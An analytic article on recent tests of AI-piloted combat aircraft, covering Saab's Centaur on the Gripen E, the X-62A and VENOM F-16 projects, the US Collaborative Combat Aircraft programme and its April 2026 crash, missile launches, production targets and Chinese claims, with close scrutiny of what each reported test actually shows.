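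In Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025), Wandt says that the Centaur agent behaved predictably and used the jet's full performance without exceeding its limits. He also describes a feint, in which it pretended to take a missile shot before coming back to attack. A feint works only if the opponent can't be sure whether a missile is coming, so if Centaur learned to feint in self-play, it had probably learned to exploit that uncertainty. But this is one pilot's impression, and the manoeuvre may only have looked like a feint.

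Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice-president for AI, estimated that Centaur had gained the equivalent of 50 pilot years of experience in a few hours of simulation. Army Recognition reports more than 500,000 simulated flight hours. That is about 57 years of flying day and night, so Bordes was probably counting continuous flight. A pilot who flew 200 hours a year would need 2,500 years to log that many. But Centaur gained this experience by fighting copies of itself, and more hours would not correct any errors in how the simulator modelled the Gripen's sensors.

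The choice of aircraft was also new. The X-62A is a one-off test jet, but Saab used a standard Gripen E and did not have to keep it on a military test range. *Sweden Demonstrates Artificial Intelligence in Gripen E Air Combat Trials* (Donald, 2025) explains that the Gripen keeps its mission software separate from its flight-critical software. Engineers can therefore add an agent without repeating the expensive tests that clear a jet to fly. Saab planned more flights in 2025 and was considering a simulated contest between two AI-flown Gripens and two crewed ones.

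### Have Remy

Have Remy was a student project at the US Air Force Test Pilot School that tested agents on the last part of the sequence, evading a missile. Lockheed Martin built the agents, and the project was the first in which the company's AI directly controlled the X-62A. According to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), the students defined the scenario, helped shape the training and tried the agents in an F-16 simulator before flying with them. The training took hours and covered billions of simulated missions.

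The students flew more than 100 test points on the X-62A. A test point is one planned flight condition that a crew flies and records, so the figure does not mean that the agents evaded 100 missiles. Lockheed Martin does not give a success rate or explain how the testers represented the missile, which was almost certainly simulated. If the agents received the simulated missile's exact position, they avoided the hardest part of evasion, which is working out whether anyone has fired and where the missile is.

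The company claims "robust sim-to-real transfer", meaning that the agents behaved in flight much as they had in the simulator. The team also tried out monitoring software that could check this by comparing an agent's behaviour in flight with its simulated performance. Published figures from that software would be better evidence than the number of test points. Engineers could recreate what an agent had done in flight, correct the behaviour in simulation and send an update to the jet within hours.

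Have Remy comes close to the training that Wood recommends for handlers, because the students helped shape the agents before flying with them. It was a good opportunity to test whether pilots who had helped train an agent could predict its failures better than pilots who had not, but Lockheed Martin reports no such comparison.

### Have Heat

Have Heat tested the first part of the sequence, finding an aircraft and flying into position against it. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School fitted the X-62A with Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that crewed fighters already carry. An agent used the pod's data to intercept a T-38 jet trainer. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs.

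Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the test "closed-loop" because the sensor's data steered the jet and the jet's movements changed what the sensor could see. A hard turn might put the target behind a wing or at the edge of the pod's view. An agent trained on perfect data has no reason to avoid such turns. With a real sensor, it has to keep the target in sight as it closes in.

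Have Heat was an advance on the 2023 dogfights, but Centaur had used the Gripen's sensors to track a crewed fighter in a similar test ten months earlier. Have Heat provides slightly better evidence because Lockheed Martin gave a count of 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights.

That count still doesn't give a success rate, because nobody has published the number of attempts. The same 27 intercepts could come from an excellent agent or a poor one:

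| Attempts | Success rate in the test | Lowest true rate that would fit, at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 100% | 89% |
| 30 | 90% | 76% |
| 40 | 68% | 53% |
| 54 | 50% | 38% |

The testers would also have to say what counted as an attempt. Suppose the agent started 40 intercepts and succeeded in 27, and the pod lost the T-38 in ten of the others. If the testers excluded those ten as sensor faults, they would report 27 successes in 30 attempts instead of 27 in 40. A lost track is one of the most important failures to include when testing whether an agent can fight with a real sensor. Ron Fehlen, who runs Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, said that the flights showed the AI working "effectively and reliably". They may well have shown that it was effective, but readers can't judge its reliability without the missing number.

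The difficulty also depends on how the T-38 flew, because a trainer that holds its course is much easier to intercept than a fighter trying to escape. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force described the T-38's manoeuvres or explained how the agent judged distance, which an infrared sensor alone measures poorly. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades, aligns human researchers* that the X-62A will get a radar in the next phase of its upgrade. Tests with both sensors could show how an agent responds when their readings conflict.

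At the same time, the school ran a second project, Have Holidays, in which engineers put another developer's agent on the jet and tested new safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within the limits its operators set.

### VENOM turns standard F-16s into test jets

Only one X-62A exists, so it can't be used to test a team of aircraft. The Air Force and DARPA are therefore modifying six other F-16s under a project called VENOM, short for Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model. (Viper is the pilots' name for the F-16.) D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, notes that the first of them flew about two years after the modifications began.

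DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), an Air Force release, reports that ground tests and simulation began in 2024. In June 2026, pilots at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida began flying the modified jets to check that they still worked safely with the new equipment. In July, an agent took control in the air while a pilot in the cockpit monitored it.

The equipment behind the pilot's switch between human and AI control connects the agent to the flight controls and mission systems, including the sensors. Valpiani, then DARPA's manager for the work, said the team had done this "without changing the jet's core software". Engineers therefore do not have to rebuild the F-16's flight software for each new agent, and the jet can go back to flying as a normal F-16. The Gripen E has a similar separation by design, but the much older F-16 was not designed to host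 an AI agent.

The July flights showed that the equipment worked, but they provide little evidence about combat performance. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force mentioned an opponent or a simulated shot, or said how many flights took place. VENOM's main contribution so far is its six jets, which can fly more tests than a single jet and can fly them together.

### AIR and the problem of many aircraft

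DARPA plans to use the VENOM jets in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which focuses on fights beyond visual range involving several aircraft. Lt. Col. Patrick Highland took over as the programme's manager in July 2026. He is almost certainly the Highland who led the ACE experiment that measured pilots' trust during dogfights. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, Highland describes moving from one aircraft to several over the next year or two. DARPA wants the work to lead to human pilots commanding teams of uncrewed jets.

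DARPA can try this in the F-16s with a person in every cockpit, which makes the tests safer but harder to complete. If each pilot had a 10 per cent chance of taking over during a run, a single jet would finish 90 per cent of its runs entirely under AI control, but four jets would all do so in only about 66 per cent of runs (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66). A takeover in one jet also changes the fight for the other three, because their AI agents then have to work with a human whose moves they may not expect.

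Valpiani thought AI had great potential to help people manage the complexity of combat beyond visual range, but he presented AIR as a way to settle his doubts about how well AI would perform and whether it could be trusted. Highland sounded more confident in the same announcement and spoke of an opportunity to create "dominant autonomy" for fights between groups of aircraft. The published tests support Valpiani's caution, because Centaur and the Have Heat agent each flew one jet against one opponent, and no tester has reported a run in which the opponent tried to fool the agent's sensors.

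Neither DARPA nor the Air Force appears to have announced another VENOM flight since July. The next claim about several aircraft came in November 2026, when Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reported Shield AI's statement that its Hivemind software had enabled several of the Air Force's uncrewed jets to fly in formation and carry out "collaborative beyond-visual-range counter-air tactics". The test went further than anything announced for the F-16s if the jets divided targets and shared sensor data against real aircraft, but a planned pattern flown against simulated aircraft would mainly have tested the formation flying and the data link.

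## 2023 to 2026: Uncrewed wingmen reach production in the United States

The US Air Force tested low-cost uncrewed jets as wingmen years before it ordered any for service. In December 2020 one such jet, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, flew in formation with an F-22 and an F-35 over Arizona. Skyborg, a programme of the Air Force Research Laboratory, aimed to write software that could fly several types of cheap aircraft. In May 2021 an F-16 test pilot watched one of them, a UTAP-22, fly under the control of its own computer over the Gulf of Mexico.

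Formation flying tests few of the skills that a wingman needs in combat. Fighter pilots also had plenty to do already. Roza's *The Air Force's next-gen fighter jets may act like Star Wars' C-3PO* quotes a historian who counted 20 pieces of information on an F-16's head-up display and about 16 choices on its control stick. Britt Hurst, a former F-15 pilot at Collins Aerospace, told Roza that he couldn't say how many years it would take to turn a fighter pilot into essentially an air battle manager.

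Five companies competed for Increment 1, the first batch of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*, the service chose General Atomics and Anduril in 2024 to develop their designs further, and passed over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

| | YFQ-42A Vengeance | YFQ-44A Fury |
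|---|---|---|
| Maker | General Atomics | Anduril |
| First flight | August 2025 | October 2025 |
| Outside company's mission software flown in early 2026 | Collins Aerospace's Sidekick | Shield AI's Hivemind |
| Where it carries missiles | Internal bay | Under the wings |
| First AIM-120 launch announced | 30 November 2026 | 15 July 2026 |

The Y in these names stands for prototype, the F for fighter and the Q for uncrewed. The production versions drop the Y and are called the FQ-42A and FQ-44A. Older articles call the General Atomics jet Dark Merlin. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink introduced the name Vengeance in September 2026.

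The dates of Anduril's and General Atomics' first flights show little about which company had the better AI pilot. Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* attributes a delay of several months at Anduril to its push to have semi-autonomous software ready. General Atomics flew first and added another company's mission software six months later.

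### What happens to a pilot's order

The F-22 will probably be the first fighter to lead these aircraft in service. If an F-22 pilot wants an uncrewed jet to patrol an area to her north, her order goes through five stages.

1. She picks the jet, the task and the area on a cockpit interface, which turns her choices into a digital message.
2. A data link carries the message to the uncrewed jet by radio.
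3. Mission autonomy works out a patrol route and sends headings, heights and speeds to the flight layer.
4. Flight autonomy turns these into movements of the control surfaces and throttle.
5. The aircraft responds. Its position, fuel state and sensor data travel back over the data link to her display.

A fault at any stage can look the same to the pilot, who sees only a jet that isn't doing what she asked. Even if each of the five stages worked 98 per cent of the time and the faults were independent, only about 90 per cent of orders would succeed (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90).

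F-22 pilots have tried this chain in at least three publicised tests. The first, in October 2025, used an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet that the company flies as a stand-in for a CCA. Lockheed Martin (2025), which led the test, said the pilot commanded the drone "to execute a specific mission profile". L3Harris supplied the data links, and both aircraft carried software-defined radios, which let engineers change the signals without replacing the hardware.

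New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* dates this flight to 19 November, the day Lockheed Martin announced it. The article also describes the pilot as "on the loop", which fairly describes how the drone flew its route but doesn't specify who would approve a shot.

In February 2026 an F-22 pilot at Edwards Air Force Base gave an MQ-20 a wider set of tasks. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* lists combat air patrols, waypoint changes and engagements with simulated threats. David Alexander, who runs General Atomics' aircraft business, said the software carried out the pilot's orders and also used the drone's own sensors to make "independent decisions". He gave no example, so it is hard to tell whether the drone chose a target or only adjusted its route.

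The test in October 2026 used an actual CCA, a single YFQ-44A. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the pilot acted as a "quarterback" and gave high-level directives, which software on the drone interpreted to carry out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reports that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or tasks, or whose software flew the drone.

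Together, the tests are good evidence that an F-22 pilot can send an order to an uncrewed jet and get a suitable response. They are weaker evidence about how well this would work in combat, because each test involved only one pilot and one drone, and the testers did not publish how many orders failed or had to be repeated.

### The trouble with tablets

In the October 2025 test, the F-22 pilot controlled the drone from a tablet. SlashGear reports that General Atomics' vice-president for advanced programmes admitted to The War Zone that it is very hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. At 600 knots, a pilot who looks down for six seconds travels a nautical mile.

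Army helicopter crews have had the same problem. Maj. Gen. Cain Baker, who commands the Army's aviation school, said that several iPads in one cockpit overload the crew, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*. He mainly wants to solve this by having the drones share what they detect and steer around threats without consulting the cockpit each time, much as scout helicopter crews once worked ahead of him without calling "every two seconds".

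A rough calculation shows why Baker's remedy matters as much as a better screen. Let *t* be the time a pilot spends on each order, *T* the time before a drone needs another one, and *f* the share of her attention that she can spare. The number of drones she can lead is then about

*N* = *f* × *T* / *t*

If she can spare a fifth of her attention, the formula gives these results:

| Each drone needs an order every | Drones she can lead at 8 seconds per order | Drones she can lead at 4 seconds per order |
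|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 minute | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 7.5 | 15 |

A pilot can control twice as many drones if the interface halves the time per order, and five times as many if the software can work alone for five minutes instead of one. The Air Force has planned on about 1,000 CCAs for 500 crewed fighters, or two each, which pilots could manage if either the interface or the software improved a little. But the formula overestimates how many drones a pilot can control because it spreads the orders evenly over time. In a real fight, both drones are likely to require the pilot's attention when she is busiest.

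It is less clear whether the pilot still used a tablet in the February 2026 test. SlashGear reports that the test replaced the tablet set-up with "government autonomy software" on the F-22, paired with Autonodyne's Bashi Pilot Vehicle Interface. The pilot therefore probably used Bashi, but its name doesn't indicate what kind of screen displayed it. Lockheed Martin also used the term "pilot vehicle interface" for the October 2025 test, in which SlashGear says the pilot had a tablet. Both terms can describe the same equipment, since the interface is the controls and the tablet is the device that displays them.

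SlashGear's account also seems to treat two pieces of software as one. Alexander describes the autonomy software as reading the drone's sensors and following commands from the F-22, so at least part of it must have run on the drone. The pilot probably used the software on the F-22 to send those commands.

### One standard for several AI pilots

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is the government's standard link between mission software and aircraft. Each software company and aircraft maker builds to it once, so six companies and two types of aircraft would need eight connections. Without the standard, engineers would have to connect every company's program to every type of aircraft separately, which would take 12. A third type of aircraft would add one connection with the standard, instead of six.

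General Atomics had paid for its own demonstration of a version of this idea in 2025, when an MQ-20 switched in flight between the company's software and Shield AI's Hivemind. The YFQ-42A's February 2026 flight with Collins's software used the government standard, and a ground operator sent the jet commands for more than four hours, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026).

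Three companies are now competing to supply the software for two aircraft, which makes six possible pairings. The clearest public accounts cover three of them: Collins on the YFQ-42A, and both Shield AI and Anduril on the YFQ-44A. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, therefore went somewhat beyond the evidence when he said in February that tests with several companies proved that the service was "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor".

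A shared standard also can't make a program equally good on every aircraft. It ensures that the jet can interpret an instruction to turn, but the mission software still needs data on how tightly that jet can turn, how much fuel the turn will burn and which way its sensors will then point. An agent that learned its tactics through reinforcement learning in a simulation of one aircraft may fly another badly. The Naval Institute's proposal to certify each combination of software, aircraft and mission separately would therefore still make sense even if every company followed the standard perfectly.

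Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026) reports that the Navy, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command have agreed with the Air Force on a common baseline for autonomy, the reference architecture and the data link. The services eventually want to hand control of these aircraft to each other in flight.

### The crash of 6 April 2026

At about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from General Atomics' airport in California. Nobody was hurt, but the company lost the aircraft. Defense Daily's *GA-ASI Lays Out No Date for Resumption Of YFQ-42A Flights After Mishap* reports that the company stopped flight tests while it looked for the cause. It resumed them in May, after changing the software. Accounts of how long the pause lasted range from about a month to six weeks.

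General Atomics blamed the mishap on "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* traces the fault to a new, high-performance autopilot that the company had developed for the prototype, which would make this a failure of flight autonomy rather than mission autonomy.

An autopilot needs the aircraft's weight because a heavier jet has to fly faster to stay up. The minimum flying speed rises with the square root of the weight. In an invented case, an autopilot calculates that a jet can fly at 140 knots, but the jet is 10 per cent heavier than the software assumes. The true minimum is

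140 × √1.10 ≈ 147 knots

so an autopilot that raised the nose at 142 knots would be asking for more lift than the wings could give.

The centre of gravity affects how the jet responds to its controls. When a gust pushes the nose up, a stable aircraft tends to bring it back down. This tendency is stronger the further the centre of gravity lies ahead of a point called the neutral point. If the autopilot assumes a distance of 12 inches and the true distance is 6, the correcting force is half the assumed strength. The autopilot will then move the controls by the wrong amount, and may correct too far one way and then too far the other. Just after take-off, the jet has very little height in which to recover. Its weight and centre of gravity also change during a flight as it burns fuel or releases a missile.

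The crash is therefore poor evidence about whether AI can fight. General Atomics has not attributed it to a learned policy or a tactical decision, and an ordinary autopilot without AI could make the same mistake. The company's explanation is also not evidence that the mission software was working well, because the flight ended before that software could have done much.

The accident shows that flight software, which people tend to take for granted, can still fail. Reports on AI pilots concentrate on the tactical software, but an uncrewed fighter needs new flight software too, and it has no safety pilot. Run-time assurance might not have helped either, because a monitor that took the same wrong weight from the autopilot would have miscalculated the recovery. A monitor protects the jet much better if it estimates the weight independently, for example from how the jet accelerates on the runway.

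### Aircraft and software under separate contracts

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded both companies contracts to finish developing their aircraft and produce them. Helfrich said the April crash played no part in the decision. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the contracts cover the first three production lots and came four months ahead of schedule. The Air Force invited all five original bidders to compete again, then chose the same two.

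The service keeps the price classified. It aimed to pay no more than a third of the cost of an F-35, or a little under $30 million per aircraft, and Helfrich said it was doing at least that well. In September, Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes* estimated the cost of the air vehicle alone at $20 million, with the equipment for each mission adding to that.

Both companies are building aircraft, but much of the public money for production has yet to arrive. DefenseScoop reported in June that the Air Force would award the first lot once Congress approved the 2027 budget. In the autumn, Congress instead passed a stopgap law that kept spending at roughly the 2026 level until 11 December. Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) notes that General Atomics has been paying for part of its early production itself.

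The Air Force is buying the mission software separately. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six approved suppliers: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. The service can order licences from any of them over six years. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won funding to compete to be the main supplier for Increment 1.

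The contest has two six-month phases. After the first, which ends around mid-December 2026, the Air Force will assess how close each program is to the standard for initial operational use and keep one or two companies. It plans to choose the winner by summer 2027. Helfrich also described a large fly-off at the three-year point, in which the Air Force could compare all the software on the market and switch to another supplier.

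Six months is a short time in which to tell good software from slightly better software. Suppose that one program completes 90 per cent of its tasks and another 80 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, testers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 196

independent trials of each program. At one flight a day, the trials of a single program would take more than six months. The Air Force will almost certainly have to rely on simulation for most of the comparison, and flights will mainly serve to check the simulator.

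Anduril is unusual in the contest because it also makes one of the two aircraft, the YFQ-44A. It knows that aircraft better than its rivals do, and it could also supply the AI pilot for General Atomics' jet. A fair test would fly each finalist's software on both aircraft.

The Air Force says it will pay the full licence fee under the software contract only if a company provides a capability "aligned with warfighter needs and feedback". Unlike an ordinary sale, this gives the company a reason to keep improving its software after it wins the contract.

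But operator feedback measures something different from reliability. In CAE's simulator study, participants' trust ratings during a mission did not correlate significantly with their performance. If pilots' opinions alone determined the fee, a company could earn more by making its software feel predictable than by reducing its errors. The Air Force also intends to count combat performance, but it will have no such data until the aircraft are used in war. Training records of missed errors and needless takeovers would fill part of that gap. The Air Force has not published a formula for weighing these measures.

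### Two missiles and two digital targets

The YFQ-44A fired its first AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert, in a test the Air Force announced on 15 July 2026. The YFQ-42A followed in November. Both jets fired at a computer-simulated aircraft. Both had first flown with inert missiles while engineers checked how the jets handled.

Accounts differ on whether the July missile was live. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* calls it live, while Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) and C4ISRNET's *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026) call it inert. The missile most likely had a working rocket motor but no explosive warhead, which would make the test "live fire" in the sense that the weapon left the aircraft and flew.

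Gen. Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told reporters that the missile not only launched but also locked on to its target and tracked it, according to TechNews' *進度扳回一城，Anduril YFQ-44A 成功實彈試射 AIM-120* (2026). An AIM-120 normally follows radar echoes from its target in the last part of its flight. A digital target produces no echoes, so the missile was most likely following simulated position data. That would test the connection between the jet and the missile, and perhaps the missile's steering, but not its ability to find a real aircraft.

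In DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), the Air Force states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same release, Gen. Dale White, who manages the programme, says Collaborative Combat Aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

Anduril's account helps to reconcile them. 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120* (2026) reports that Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice-president, said the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage the target, and the aircraft fired as directed. The operator therefore chose to attack, and the software handled the steps that followed.

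It is still uncertain how much those steps included. An operator might order an attack and leave the software to fly into position and choose when to launch, perhaps three minutes later. Or the operator might approve the launch only after the software has flown into position. The Air Force could describe both as a human decision, but only in the second would the operator decide with the latest information. White's phrase fits the first a little better. Which arrangement is acceptable is part of the wider dispute about who decides to fire.

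New Atlas goes further than Anduril did, reporting that Lattice found the target on its own, locked on and worked out an intercept course. Shushnar's statement that the software "took in" a track suggests instead that something else supplied the target's position. New Atlas also reports that US protocol forbids autonomous weapon release, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons contains no general ban on it, and the Air Force's promise about human control applies to the CCA programme.

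The official release on the July test omits much of what a reader would need to judge it, including the launch distance, the target's movements, the time between the order and the shot, and how close the missile came. The Air Force also did not give the launch date. TechNews attributes the lack of detail to operational security. That is a reasonable ground for withholding the distance, but outsiders cannot check the claim of success without more detail.

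The main technical advance in the November launch was the internal bay, which Singsit (2026) names in the headline, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. An internal bay reduces drag and makes a jet harder to detect by radar, but its doors have to open in flight and the missile has to clear the aircraft safely.

### From test range to exercise

The Air Force has also begun to learn how ordinary units would use these jets. In July 2026, airmen at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada flew several YFQ-44A sorties in an exercise on operating from scattered bases. They refuelled the jets, loaded inert missiles and sent the jets up again. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that the Air Force's operational testers collected data, and that the aircraft flew alongside crewed ones in simulated scenarios.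 The exercise tested maintenance and procedure more than AI, but fast turnaround matters because a jet that takes a day to prepare for its next flight adds little to a fighting force, however good its software.

The strongest claims about combat still come from simulators. Kendall, who had by then left office, said in July that in exercises with pilots in simulated cockpits, the side with CCAs was "beating the crap out of" the side without them and losing no crewed fighters. He gave no scores, and the result may depend on how the organisers set up the sides. It would be surprising if four F-35s with eight CCAs lost to four F-35s alone. At $20 million each, eight CCAs cost about as much as two F-35s, so a better comparison would give the other side six F-35s.

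Kendall made a sounder practical point, that trust would come from experience, first in simulators, where pilots can fly many more trials, and then in exercises. He worried that the Air Force would retreat because of early setbacks. That is a real risk, although the service resumed flights within weeks of the April crash and ordered the aircraft the following month.

The first large exercise for the two aircraft is Emerald Flag, in Florida. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base for the exercise. Neither type can currently refuel in the air, so the trip gives some idea of their range. Crewed aircraft almost certainly escorted them, because US aviation rules restrict where uncrewed jets can fly.

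Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations for the unit that develops CCA tactics, said in September that the exercise would be the first live trial of the whole CCA chain. The uncrewed jets would join older and newer crewed fighters in a mock attack on enemy air power. "It'll be small," he said, and he expected to learn as much about trust as about whether the radio and the button for designating a target worked.

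By 3 December 2026 the aircraft had arrived, but the Air Force had not published any results. The most useful would be how many orders pilots gave, how many the jets carried out correctly and how often someone on the ground had to step in. An announcement that the aircraft "integrated successfully" would not answer any of these questions. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) covers as a first the November flight in which Hivemind had several CCAs fly in formation and practise long-range tactics. The same questions apply to that flight.

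### How many aircraft, and by when

A figure of more than 1,000 AI-flown warplanes by 2028 has circulated since the coverage of Kendall's F-16 flight in May 2024. It probably combines two separate parts of the plan, the size of the eventual fleet and the date when the first aircraft were due. C4ISRNET describes the original goal for Increment 1 as 100 to 150 aircraft, with 1,000 as a longer-term aim, so the Air Force was not close to buying 1,000 by 2028. Its current targets are:

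| Target | Date |
|---|---|
| At least 150 CCAs | End of the decade |
| At least 500 CCAs | 2032 |
| About 1,000 CCAs | No date announced |

Meink announced the target of 500 CCAs in September 2026. Trevithick (2026) calls it an increase over recent plans in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. Some headlines suggested a larger target. The total in MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* combines the 500 CCAs with 500 Massed Modular Aircraft, a separate and cheaper type meant to succeed the MQ-9 Reaper.

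The new target requires production to speed up sharply. If the Air Force has 150 CCAs at the end of 2030 and 500 at the end of 2032, the companies will have to deliver 175 a year in 2031 and 2032. Anduril says it aims to build 150 a year, so the two companies could probably meet the target if General Atomics built at least 25 a year.

Money looks like the harder constraint. Buying 175 aircraft a year at $20 million each would cost $3.5 billion annually, excluding mission equipment. For 2027, the Air Force requested $996.5 million to buy CCAs, less than a third of that amount, and a further $1.37 billion for research and development. Meink said the goal depends on Congress providing more money and steadier budgets.

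The Air Force does not yet treat the jets as replacements for crewed fighters. The Vanguard USA's *Air Force just starting CCA drone sustainment planning* reports that the service does not count the 500 CCAs among the 1,509 combat fighters it says it needs by 2035, although Lt. Gen. David Tabor said the CCAs could reduce that number in later plans. NDTV's *US Air Force Warns AI-Powered Robot Fighters Could Surpass Human Pilots* reports that Lt. Gen. Christopher Niemi predicted in testimony to senators in May that "a robot fighter" will one day be better than a crewed one.

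The Air Force also has to keep the aircraft flying. Lt. Gen. Linda Hurry, who heads the command responsible for maintenance and supply, said in October 2026 that it was "just starting to develop the sustainment framework" for CCAs. She put the Air Force's existing shortage of spare parts at $14 billion. The planned purchase price of the jets is low, but the Air Force will get less combat power for its money if many of them are waiting for parts.

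## 2024 to 2026: What other air forces have shown

Reports from outside the United States are often harder to check than American ones. In China, the developers, the air force and much of the press belong to the state. In Europe, the source is usually a company trying to sell an aircraft. A reader needs to separate what a country showed from what it only claimed, and ask who could check each report.

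### A real dogfight between two drones

The best-known Chinese claim, that an AI beat a human pilot in a real dogfight, comes from an airborne test with two drones. The AI flew one, and the human flew the other by remote control, as Chen describes in *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*. Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight* repeats the claim and quotes the study based on that test, which came out about a month after AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022.

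Remote control puts a human pilot at a disadvantage because the pilot can't feel the aircraft move and the radio link adds a delay. For example, if the link delays the picture and the pilot's commands by a total of a quarter of a second, and the opponent crosses the view at 40 degrees per second, the pilot's response is about 10 degrees behind. A program on board the drone doesn't have this delay. A fairer test would run the AI on the ground and send its commands over the same link, or put the human in a cockpit.

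The researchers put the AI on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a computer module about the size of a bank card, instead of a rack of computers, which the AlphaDogfight Trials had not done. According to the South China Morning Post article, they also kept the decision-making software independent of any particular aircraft so it could work on almost any Chinese fighter. That claim goes well beyond what the test showed, because software that runs on many aircraft may still fly most of them badly.

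*Flying* calls China the first to hold an aerial dogfight with AI. That may be right if a dogfight requires two real aircraft, since the X-62A did not fly against a crewed F-16 until September 2023. But the American test used full-size fighters with a person in each, which is much harder to do safely.

An earlier Chinese claim involved only simulators. *AI-Piloted Fighter Jets* (Schneier, June 2021) relayed a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of a report in the state-run Global Times. The newspaper had reported that an AI shot down several Chinese pilots in a handful of virtual exercises. The Georgetown summary said observers outside China advised taking state media with "a grain of salt", but it also described the result as possible, given the AlphaDogfight final the year before.

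One of those pilots was probably Fang Guoyu, the winner of an air combat assessment. Tate, in *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training*, cites a report in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, that Fang fought an AI opponent in a simulator and could beat it at first. The claim is believable, but an outsider can't judge the AI's skill without knowing the rules of the simulation and the number of fights.

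### How "Red Eye" became an AI pilot

Later articles presented a different Chinese study as a story about an AI pilot. The Star's *China’s red-eye AI just killed human pilots’ last hope* (2025) describes a method for predicting where an enemy aircraft will go, which scientists at the Northwest Institute of Mechanical & Electrical Engineering published in late 2024. An infrared camera detects small movements of the wings and tail, and software uses them to predict the next manoeuvre. The scientists claimed that even an agile fighter such as the F-15 would be almost defenceless.

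The method works because an aircraft moves its control surfaces before it changes direction. A gun has to aim at the place where the target will be when the shell arrives. If the shell takes *t* seconds and the target's acceleration differs from the prediction by *a*, the shell misses by about

½ × *a* × *t*²

A shell might take one second to travel roughly a kilometre. Over that second, a prediction that missed a 4 G turn altogether would be wrong by about 20 metres. EurAsian Times reports that the method cuts the error to under two metres, a tenfold improvement. For a one-second flight, that means predicting the acceleration to within about 0.4 G.

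However, a camera can't detect a manoeuvre before the pilot starts it. If she begins a new 4 G turn half a second after the gun fires, she will be about five metres from the predicted position when the shell arrives. An error below two metres is possible only if the shell arrives very quickly or the pilot doesn't change course after the shot. The method might still make a gun much more dangerous, but a pilot would keep some ability to evade its fire by turning unpredictably.

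Other outlets made larger claims as they retold the story. SOFX's headline, *China’s ‘Red Eye’ AI Defeats Human Pilots in Dogfight Simulations*, presented the prediction method as an opponent that had beaten people. EurAsian Times wrote that the AI was tested against F-15 flight profiles "in the real world" and stayed ahead of the human pilot every time. SlashGear then called Red Eye "China's AI pilot program".

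The study, as The Star describes it, doesn't support any of these versions, because the software predicted manoeuvres and didn't fly an aircraft. The scientists most likely tested it on recorded or simulated F-15 flight paths, since a Chinese institute is unlikely to have had F-15s to film in mock combat. A pilot whose recorded flight path is replayed can't react to being shot at, so it would be wrong to say she lost a fight.

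### Models, parades and flights

Foreign analysts can photograph what is displayed at Chinese air shows. They can tell a small model from a full-size aircraft, but they can learn little about the software from photographs.

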